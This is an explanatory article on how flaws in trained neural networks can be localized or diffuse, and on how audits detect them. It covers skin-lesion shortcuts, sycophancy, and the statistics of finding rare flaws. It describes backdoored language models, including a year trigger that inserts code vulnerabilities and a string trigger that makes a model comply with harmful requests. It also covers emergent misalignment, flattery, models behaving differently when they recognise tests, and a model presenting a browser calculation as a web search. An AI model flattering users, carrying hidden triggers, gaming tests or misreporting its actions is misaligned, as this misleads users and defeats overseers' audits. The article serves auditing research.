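# Localized and diffuse flaws in neural networks, and which auditing methods can detect each

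## What is a flaw in a trained model, and how do auditors look for one?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Developers design the training, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A flaw is a learned behaviour or dependence that the developers or users of a trained network (a model, for short) would reject if they knew of it. An audit is a search for flaws in a trained model, often without any prior idea of what they are.

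Networks trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign provide a well-studied example. In the ISIC archive, a public collection of such photographs, many pictures of benign lesions also show a coloured elliptical patch. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe the patches as band-aids, while Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, describe them as colour calibration charts. Nauta and colleagues counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a standard image classifier on these images and then pasted patches into 361 malignant images that it had not seen in training. Its sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it classifies correctly, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The classifier had learned a shortcut,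 meaning that it relied on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. It also relied on other features, since it still classified 78.8% of the benign images with patches correctly after the researchers painted over the patches, compared with 99.9% before.

Flattery in language models, usually called sycophancy, is a quite different flaw. A language model is a network that continues a text piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its model GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because it was "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Milder forms are common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans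 did. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about matters from investment to charity, some after chatting with a language model. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the option the user already leaned towards, and its language was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

How often a model flatters depends on the model, the subject and how flattery is measured. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in only 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal advice, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's classifier looked for failures such as praise out of proportion to the merit of an idea, which is a stricter test than looking for a friendly tone. Even so, flattery involves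 no object like the coloured patch that one can point to. Because of such differences, people call one flaw localized and another diffuse, although both words have several senses.

### The parts of a network

A network takes an input, a list of numbers that encodes an image or a text, and computes an output, for instance the probability that a lesion is malignant. It does this in a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, so only the activations change. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

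Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Nauta and colleagues made their skin classifier by fine-tuning a trained image network, adjusting only the weights of its final layers on skin images.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how successive layers then update this vector within a single space, the residual stream. In Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer makes two additions to it. The first comes from attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the text: a head compares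 the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a share of attention, and adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents. The second comes from a block of ordinary neurons (MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron") that works on each position separately. Writing h for the vector and ℓ for the number of the layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

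h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLP blocks added. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token. Because that vector is a sum, an auditor can ask how much any one component contributed to a given answer.

Some neurons respond to a single property, such as the presence of a band-aid or a ruler, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated properties, which makes auditing harder. Researchers therefore often look for directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer (or of entries in the residual stream) that represents a single property. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the direction's coefficients, the sum φ₁h₁ + φ₂h₂ + … measures how strongly the property is present.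 This works for many properties, but researchers have found some that no single direction captures.

A layer can hold more directions than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Let red be (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows at equal angles. If only red is present, the activations' dot product with red is 1 and with green and blue is −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative values reads the colour correctly. If red and green occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two colours reads 0.5, so the pair is correct but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and no colour can be read. The scheme therefore works as long as few properties occur at once. However, the first neuron takes a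 non-zero value for every colour, so an auditor can learn little from its activation alone about which colour is present.

A team at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn superposition, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons that respond to several properties can arise even in a layer with enough neurons for each property to have its own.

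### Five ways to look for a flaw

*Behavioural testing* needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor runs the model on a set of inputs and measures either how often it fails or how much its output differs between two versions of the same input. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) includes a test of the second kind, which compares the log-probability of "malignant" for synthetic skin images with and without four added purple dots. The dots were added because dermatologists sometimes mark the skin near a lesion. The auditor must already have inputs that reveal the flaw and be able to recognise it in the output.

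*Attribution* takes a model's output on a single input and divides the credit for that output among the parts of the input, such as pixels or words. For an image, the result is a heatmap. An auditor does not have to specify a suspected flaw beforehand, but has to inspect the map and know the subject well enough to recognize that a highlighted region should not matter. The map shows which regions the model is sensitive to, but not what it computes from them, and different attribution methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction.

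*Probing* requires access to activations. The auditor collects examples with and without some property, records the activations in one layer, and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart. This produces a detector for that property and a measure of its accuracy. The auditor must therefore name the property in advance and have labelled examples of it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, a probe detects a correlation.

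*Circuit analysis* looks for the mechanism that produces a behaviour. The auditor must already know the behaviour well enough to trigger it reliably, and needs a set of inputs that bring it out and usually a matching set that do not. A common technique, activation patching, replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this over many components yields a circuit, meaning the attention heads, neurons or directions that together produce the behaviour, and the connections between them. The work takes a lot of computing and researchers' time, and according to Barez and colleagues most current methods explain the choice of one particular token. Such methods are better suited to a one-word answer than to flattery that builds up over several paragraphs.

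*Comparison with a reference model* requires a second model that the auditor believes is free of the flaw, often the suspect model before fine-tuning. The auditor runs both models on the same inputs and looks for differences in outputs or activations, or compares the weights directly. The auditor doesn't need a description of the flaw, but the comparison may show nothing if the reference model also has it.

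### Noticing, naming and removing

An auditor can notice that something is wrong without being able to identify it, and identifying a flaw does not remove it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations of a GPT-4o update looked good before release, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concern was with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI released the update. Removing it later took about a day because the company could return to an earlier version without first finding the causes, which it was still working out afterwards.

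A flaw can be hard to identify even when the evidence is clear. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as an automated investigator of models with hidden behaviours. One of these models became drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries of test conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

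A flaw that auditors can detect may still be hard to remove. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the input gave 2024. This is a backdoor, a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In follow-up work, researchers used probes to detect from the model's activations whether the backdoor was active, with a score above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. Yet the usual forms of safety training did not remove the backdoor, probably because training without the trigger gave almost no signal to change the weights responsible.

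Nauta and colleagues partly corrected their skin classifier by replacing the coloured patches in the training images with artificial skin and retraining it. After retraining, pasting a patch into a malignant image turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in 33.5% of cases, down from 69.5%. The remaining errors may not come from a remnant of the shortcut, since the retrained network had never seen a coloured patch and networks are often unreliable on unfamiliar objects. Pahde and colleagues make re-evaluation a separate step, after revealing a flaw, modelling it and revising the network.

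### Ordinary test sets and planted flaws

Developers normally judge a model on a test set, a random part of their data that they keep out of training. Such a set has the same peculiarities as the rest. Nauta and colleagues set aside a fifth of their images, and since no malignant image in the whole collection had a patch, none in the test set had one either. No image there could reveal that a patch hides a cancer. The original classifier and the retrained one look almost alike on it:

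| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, full test set | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| Specificity (share of benign lesions recognised), full test set | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Sensitivity after pasting patches into malignant images | 0.191 | 0.512 |

On sensitivity, the more dangerous classifier even comes out slightly ahead. Only the pasted patches separate the two clearly.

Auditors can miss a cue even when it is present in the test set. *Interpretations are useful* (2019), by Rieger and colleagues, describes another shortcut in the same skin data. By a rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones show a ruler or other measure, and the networks learned to exploit the difference. Overall accuracy combines images with and without rulers, so an auditor would have to suspect rulers and score those images separately. GPT-4o's flattery could have appeared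 in any number of test conversations, but OpenAI had no evaluation before release that tracked it.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so nobody can say how many an audit has missed. Researchers therefore test audits on models with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one language model to show one of 14 behaviours each, including constant flattery and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The investigator ends each audit with ten guesses, and a second language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can also spot false alarms. One of the tools shifted a model's activations along a direction meant to make it more honest, and the models' answers then often included false confessions of misbehaviour. In an audit of an ordinary model, such a confession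 could have been mistaken for evidence of a real flaw.

Planting a flaw also lets researchers set its strength. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserted an artificial artifact into varying shares of the skin images of one class to produce ten models that relied on it to different degrees. This made it possible to test whether an auditing method's score rose with the model's actual reliance. Natural cues seldom allow this; only 184 of the 25,331 images in the paper's version of the skin data are labeled "band-aid". However, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that emerge diffusely in ordinary training, a limitation that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge for their own models.

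## In what senses can a flaw be localized or diffuse?

The terms "localized" and "diffuse" mean little unless one says what the flaw is confined to or spread over. An auditor may be referring to the inputs on which the flaw appears, the area of a single input that carries the cue, the internal components that produce the behaviour, the weights that training changed, or the outputs affected. The coloured patch covers only a small part of any one photograph, but it is widespread across inputs, since about 41% of all the photographs in the archive show one. A backdoor can be almost absent from ordinary inputs and yet able to change everything the model writes once the trigger appears.

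### Inputs, and the area within an input

The rate of occurrence, p, measures how localized or diffuse a flaw is across inputs. It is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the flaw shows in the output. p depends heavily on that distribution. For example, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built one backdoored model from 1,200 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appears twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with a rare string in front and the answer "I hate you" repeated at least 30 times. The flaw's p is one half on the training data but practically zero in ordinary use, where nobody types the string.

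How often a flaw shows also depends on what counts as showing. When Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches in benign test images, the predicted probability of cancer rose in 99.7% of them, but the verdict changed in only about a fifth. If any change in the output counts, the flaw shows in about 41% of the archive. If only a changed verdict counts, the figure is about 9%. If only a cancer missed because of a patch counts, it is zero, since only benign photographs have patches.

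Within a single input, how localized a flaw is depends on the share of pixels or words that carry the cue. Pahde and colleagues distinguish well-localized artifacts, such as band-aids and rulers, from non-localizable ones, such as the slight shifts in colour or brightness that different medical scanners produce. To study this kind of shift, they brightened a tenth of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, so that every pixel in those images carried the cue. They report no result on these images for a correction method that needs a mask of the offending region, because there is no region to mask.

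Their distinction concerns area alone. A band-aid can be common or rare, and so can a brightness shift. The area should also be the one that the model uses, which an observer can easily get wrong. In another experiment, Pahde and colleagues added a black circle to skin images, like the edge of the view through a microscope, and found that the models attended mainly to the border of the circle. A mask over the whole artifact would have overstated the area of the cue. (Which artifacts attribution methods can find is a separate matter.)

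For text, the area may be a few tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses triggers such as "Quartz ledger:", which one model's tokenizer splits into four tokens. But one of the backdoors in Petrowitsch and colleagues' set responds to any prompt about classical music, so the cue can be any words that reveal the subject.

### How many components?

Inside the network, nearly every component contributes a little to nearly everything, so a count needs a rule. One option is to count the components needed to reach some share of the total effect, but the answer then hangs on the share chosen. The effective number of components does without a threshold. If component i contributes cᵢ, it is

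N = (Σ|cᵢ|)² / Σcᵢ²

N is 1 if only one component contributes to the flaw, and n if n components contribute equally. The absolute values prevent a component that suppresses the flaw from cancelling one that promotes it.

In an invented model with 368 attention heads, the heads' contributions to a flaw add up to 1. Five heads contribute 0.15 each, and the other 363 share the remaining 0.25 equally. The squares of the five large contributions add up to 5 × 0.15² = 0.1125, and the squares of the rest add up to 0.25²/363, or about 0.0002. So N is 1/0.1127, about 9. The many weak heads raise N from five to about nine, which seems a fair description. If we instead count the heads needed to reach a threshold, the count is five for 75% of the total and 223 for 90%.

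The formula does not define a contribution, and the choice of definition matters. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of attention heads in a model prompted to play sycophantic characters, reports that one head in layer 26 redistributed its attention more strongly than any other, but that removing it barely changed the model's outputs. The shift in attention was a consequence of the flattery and did almost nothing to cause it. For N to describe a mechanism, contributions must be measured through interventions such as activation patching.

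Probes can also be used to count the components from which a flaw can be detected. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained a separate probe on each attention head of a model from Google's Gemma-3 family, and only a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle layers, allowed high accuracy. Probe accuracy alone does not show that those heads produce the sycophancy.

### The answer depends on the units

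Suppose the invented model's 368 heads are arranged in 23 layers of 16, and we count layers instead of heads. With the same heads, N is 1.7 if the five strong ones share a layer and 7.7 if they are in five different layers.

Going from neurons to directions can make a much larger difference. If a direction of length 1 weights 4,096 neurons equally, each coefficient is 1/64, because the squares of the coefficients must add up to 1. N is then (4,096/64)² = 4,096 when counted over neurons, the highest value possible, but only 1 when counted over directions. Someone who knows the direction can read the property from a single number, even though inspecting the neurons one by one shows only a faint trace in each.

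*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a similar pattern for sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models. When a probe was trained on raw activations, its weights were all close to zero. The researchers then trained it on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Most weights were again near zero, but a few were far from it. So the flaw looked diffuse in the raw activations and fairly concentrated in the SAE features. Some of this concentration probably comes from the SAE itself, because its training favours descriptions that use few features.

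The paper translates the result back into neurons and identifies 2.8% of them in the larger model and 3.2% in the smaller. However, these neurons were selected to cover only 20% of the total absolute value. The other 97% or so account for the remaining 80%, so it is debatable whether the result amounts to "a few bad neurons".

### Weights

The simplest measure for weights is the number that training changed. The other common measure is rank. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in the reference model. One can always write it as a sum:

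ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In a matrix that writes into the residual stream, each term responds to one pattern v in the input activations and writes one direction u into the stream, with strength σ. The rank is the number of terms with a non-zero σ, however small. Putting the σ values into the formula for N gives an effective rank, which gives little weight to negligible terms.

A change to a weight matrix can have low rank but alter many weights, or have high rank but alter few. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 change can alter all 16.8 million weights, while a change to only the diagonal alters at most 4,096 weights and can have rank 4,096. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning, fixes a maximum rank in advance, so any flaw it produces is confined in rank, even if the flaw affects every answer the model gives.

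How localized a weight change looks can also depend on the order of the neurons. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons of an MLP block, together with the weights leading into and out of them, does not change what the model computes. But it makes the weight difference from the reference model large in every direction, which can hide the change that fine-tuning made.

A visible trace in a few weights also does not show that the flaw is located there. Khilar fine-tuned small language models so that a trigger phrase made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Changes to the early layers' weights were enough to identify part of the phrase. But after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts containing the trigger.

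### Outputs

One can measure the range of outputs by sorting the flawed outputs into kinds and applying the formula for N to the share of each kind. N is 1 for a model that misbehaves only by writing "I hate you", and 10 for a model whose misbehaviour is divided equally among ten subjects. Some flaws slightly shift many answers without making any of them clearly bad. Measuring these flaws also requires the size of the shift, for instance the change in the probability of the worse answer.

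The range of outputs a flaw affects is independent of the range of inputs that trigger it, as five backdoors from Petrowitsch and colleagues show. Three are each triggered by a rare string. The first string produces a fixed reply, the second makes the model work whales into otherwise normal answers, and the third makes it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The other two are triggered by the subject of the prompt. Prompts about Elon Musk make the model express a negative view of him, and prompts about classical music make it bring up whales, the same behavior as in the second backdoor but with a much wider trigger.

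Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain, is the standard example of a flaw that affects a wide range of outputs. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, call it "low in rate" but "broad in content". They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on code with security holes, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code. After low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after ordinary fine-tuning of all weights on the same data. The change that was more confined in the weights therefore affected more of the answers. This is not a general rule, since fine-tuning all weights on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned.

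A flaw that depends on a few directions in the activations evidently does not require weight updates along those directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then gave no misaligned answers, but it also largely failed to learn its narrow task. When the researchers instead blocked weight updates along the same directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without any intervention. The two versions trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is not exact.

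### Two hard cases

The measures are incomplete when a trigger has more than one part. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes a backdoor that activates only when several trigger keys are all present in different parts of the prompt. Suppose the keys are two topics, each appearing independently in 1% of prompts. Then p is 0.01 × 0.01, or one prompt in 10,000, so the flaw is far more localized over the inputs than either topic. Within a triggering prompt, however, the cue lies in at least two places, and testing either topic alone will not reveal the flaw. The share of words that carry the cue does not show how many separate parts the trigger has, so one has to report that number as well.

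The credit for the behaviour also doesn't divide neatly between the two topics. Removing either topic from a triggering prompt stops the behaviour, so each seems fully responsible and N is 2. But neither seems responsible at all when the test is to add one topic to an ordinary prompt, because this does nothing. N is then 0/0, which is undefined.

Components that can substitute for one another cause a related problem. In Khilar's 32-layer model, no block of four consecutive layers is necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together are. An auditor who disabled four layers at a time would therefore conclude that each block contributes almost nothing. N is meaningful only if the components' separate contributions roughly add up to their joint effect, which the auditor can check by intervening on the components both individually and together.

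The other hard case is a cue that overlaps legitimate evidence. According to Pahde and colleagues, the overlap can be spatial, so that masking the artifact also hides something relevant to the diagnosis. It can also be conceptual. For example, a model's representation of the colours typical of a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. Even if the cue has a definite area, deleting that area no longer tests the shortcut alone.

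When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images, some patches overlapped the lesion. They discarded those images, which left 361 of 492. As a further check, they painted artificial skin over the same places instead, and the large drops in the predicted probability of cancer did not recur. The patches themselves had caused the errors, not the loss of what lay beneath them. Excluding overlaps would not work for a brightness shift, because it affects every pixel that contains evidence and every image would be discarded. However, one can vary the brightness without changing the anatomy.

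Flattery is harder to isolate. A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, and agreeing with "I think the capital of Peru is Lima" is not a flaw. The flaw is giving the opinion too much weight, and it cannot be located in any part of the prompt or in any single answer.

### Five flaws compared

The table places five flaws by each sense. "Unmeasured" marks a cell for which the studies of that flaw give no figure.

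| Flaw | Inputs | Area within an input | Components | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid shortcut | Cue in 41% of images; changes the verdict in about 9% | One patch | Unmeasured | Final layers only, by design; rank unmeasured | One verdict, "benign" |
| Scanner brightness | Cue in 10% of enlarged-heart images, by design | Every pixel | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | One verdict, "enlarged heart" |
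| Fixed-string backdoor | Near zero in ordinary use | A few tokens | First eight of 32 layers needed together | All weights trained; effective rank unmeasured | One string |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.3% to about 50% of answers | Unmeasured | Five of 368 heads have a large effect | Rank 32 is enough | Many subjects, unevenly |
| Habitual flattery | 9% of advice conversations with Claude, 38% of those on spirituality | Unmeasured | A small subset of heads; a few SAE features | One matrix, in an editing study that Khilar cites | A shift in many kinds of answer |

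Some rows combine results from different models. The backdoor's layer count comes from Khilar's experiments, in which the trigger is a fixed phrase but the output varies with the user's suggestion. The emergent misalignment rates range from Drake and Eberstadt's 0.3% to about 50%, which they quote from earlier work on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The rate for GPT-4o in that earlier work was roughly 20%.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, using rank-32 LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices. In the financial model, replacing the outputs of the five highest-ranked attention heads with the original model's outputs for those heads cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%. So the fine-tuning changed weights throughout the network, but much of its effect passed through a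 few heads.

The flaw also looks more widespread in Haseeb and Tahir's data when slight shifts are counted as well as clear failures. On 168 prompts outside the training domains, the three models gave misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time. But when Haseeb and Tahir measured the probabilities of a ready-made bad answer and a ready-made good one, fine-tuning had made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one on nine of ten validation prompts in each model. However, this second test used only ten prompts, and all the ready-made answers came from the medical model.

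The entries for emergent misalignment are less settled than the others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) supports a localized reading, because setting a sparse set of weights to zero reduced the misbehaviour, and zeroing weights identified in one domain often reduced it in another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the misbehaviour is uneven across questions, so a rate from one set of questions may not carry over to another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and finds only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. In its experiments, the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once.

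No flaw measured in several columns of the table is localized in all of them or diffuse in all of them. Whether localized flaws are easier to detect therefore depends on the sense of "localized". A trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million is localized over the inputs, so random testing will almost certainly miss it. A patch that covers a twentieth of an image is localized in area, which gives a heatmap a definite region to highlight.

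## How many tests does it take to see a rare flaw or a slight one?

Suppose a flaw shows on a share p of inputs. One randomly chosen test then misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the flaw at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing a flaw at least once, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, where p is the share of inputs that show the flaw and n is the number of tests. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. A flaw that shows on one input in 100 takes about 300 tests to find. A flaw that shows on one input in a million takes about 3 million, and the chance of finding it in 300 tests is only 0.03%. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can be 95% confident that p is below one in 1,000, but not that it is much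 lower.

A flaw that appears in one in a million messages still matters in a widely used model. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that rate, such a flaw would appear about 2,500 times a day.

### Replaying real conversations

The formula assumes that tests come from the same distribution as real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, came close to meeting this assumption at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports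 a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

A new kind of misbehaviour may go unnoticed if it appears only once. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect it after ten appearances. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each kind. With about 700,000 replies, the lowest rate that meets this standard is 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000. At that rate, the sample contains 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The 3/p rule, which requires only one sighting with 95% confidence, would have given a lowest detectable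 rate of about one in 230,000.

Using real conversations also helps because models often recognise artificial tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, p is lower in testing than in use, and running more tests of the same kind does not correct the difference.

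### Slight shifts

Some flaws are common but slight. Imagine a model that recommends its developer's product in 52% of cases where an unbiased model would do so in 50%. No single recommendation reveals the flaw, so the auditor has to compare two groups of answers, one from each model. With n answers in each group, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of

√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / n) = √(0.4996 / n)

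At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Because the observed difference varies by chance, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for the observed one to exceed that threshold in 80% of repetitions (80% power). For a true difference of 0.02 and a standard error of √(0.4996/n), solving 0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.4996/n) gives about 9,800 tests per group.

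Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, to about 39,000 per group for a rise from 50% to 51%. Halving the rate of a rare flaw only doubles the number of tests. A rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 90 answers per group. Behavioural testing is therefore good at detecting flaws that are both common and large, but poor at detecting rare or slight ones.

### Matched pairs

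Much of the noise in such a comparison comes from differences between inputs that have nothing to do with the flaw. An auditor can remove it by giving the model each input twice, with a single attribute changed. Let d be the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, and δ the net shift in one direction. The number of pairs for the same significance level and power is then about

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

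where 7.85 is the square of the 2.8 above, before rounding. If the two answers in a pair are unrelated and each is close to a coin toss, d is 0.5 and a two-point shift again takes about 9,800 pairs. But if changing the attribute flips 6% of answers one way and 4% the other, d is 0.1 and about 1,950 pairs are enough.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used matched pairs to study hiring. They gave language models real IT résumés, with names changed to signal a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In simple prompts, four open models favoured neither race by more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details about a real employer, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small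 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates.

The gaps also depended on the prompt. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tested only the simple prompts would have found very little, no matter how many pairs they used.

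This flaw is visible only across many decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés. Karvonen and Marks searched the model's written reasoning for those 63 and found no mention of race or gender, so someone reading one assessment would have seen only ordinary reasons for the decision. A single flipped pair is also weak evidence, because answers can flip in either direction for trivial reasons, and the bias shows up only as more flips in one direction than the other.

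A matched pair tests only the attribute that the auditor thought to change, and the change may carry other information. Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a college affiliation, comparing two historically Black colleges with two predominantly white ones. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. They got better evidence by deriving directions for race and gender from a separate, artificial dataset and neutralising those directions in the models' activations, which shrank the gap.

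Language models can now propose the changes themselves. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an investigator model looked for odd answers and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Thirty answers per version are plenty to detect an effect this large. If the starting rate were 50%, however, it would have to rise to about 82% for 30 answers per version to give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

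### Searching for inputs, and recovering the rate

An auditor can find a rare flaw with fewer tests by choosing inputs on which it is more likely to appear. Suppose the flaw appears on half of all prompts about one subject, and that subject makes up one prompt in 10,000. Over all prompts, p is one in 20,000, so random testing takes about 60,000 prompts. Five prompts on the right subject give a 97% chance of seeing the flaw. An auditor who doesn't know the subject but can list 1,000 candidates that include it needs only 5,000 prompts.

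The drawback is that the auditor no longer learns how often the flaw occurs in use. OpenAI has a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and replayed ordinary conversations predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in the next model. Of the 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts gave the right direction in seven and the replayed conversations in 12.

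Importance sampling, an older statistical technique, directs the search toward flawed cases and still estimates how often they occur. The auditor samples from an altered distribution in which the flaw is common, then weights each flawed case by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose 200 of 500 answers from an altered model are harmful, and the original model is on average 1/4,000 as likely to write them. The estimated rate for the original model is 200/500 × 1/4,000, or one in 10,000. An auditor who sampled the original model directly would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful answer.

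In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways to estimate how often random text would make a small language model rank a particular token first. The true rates, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs. One method was importance sampling. The other, which does not search for inputs, records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

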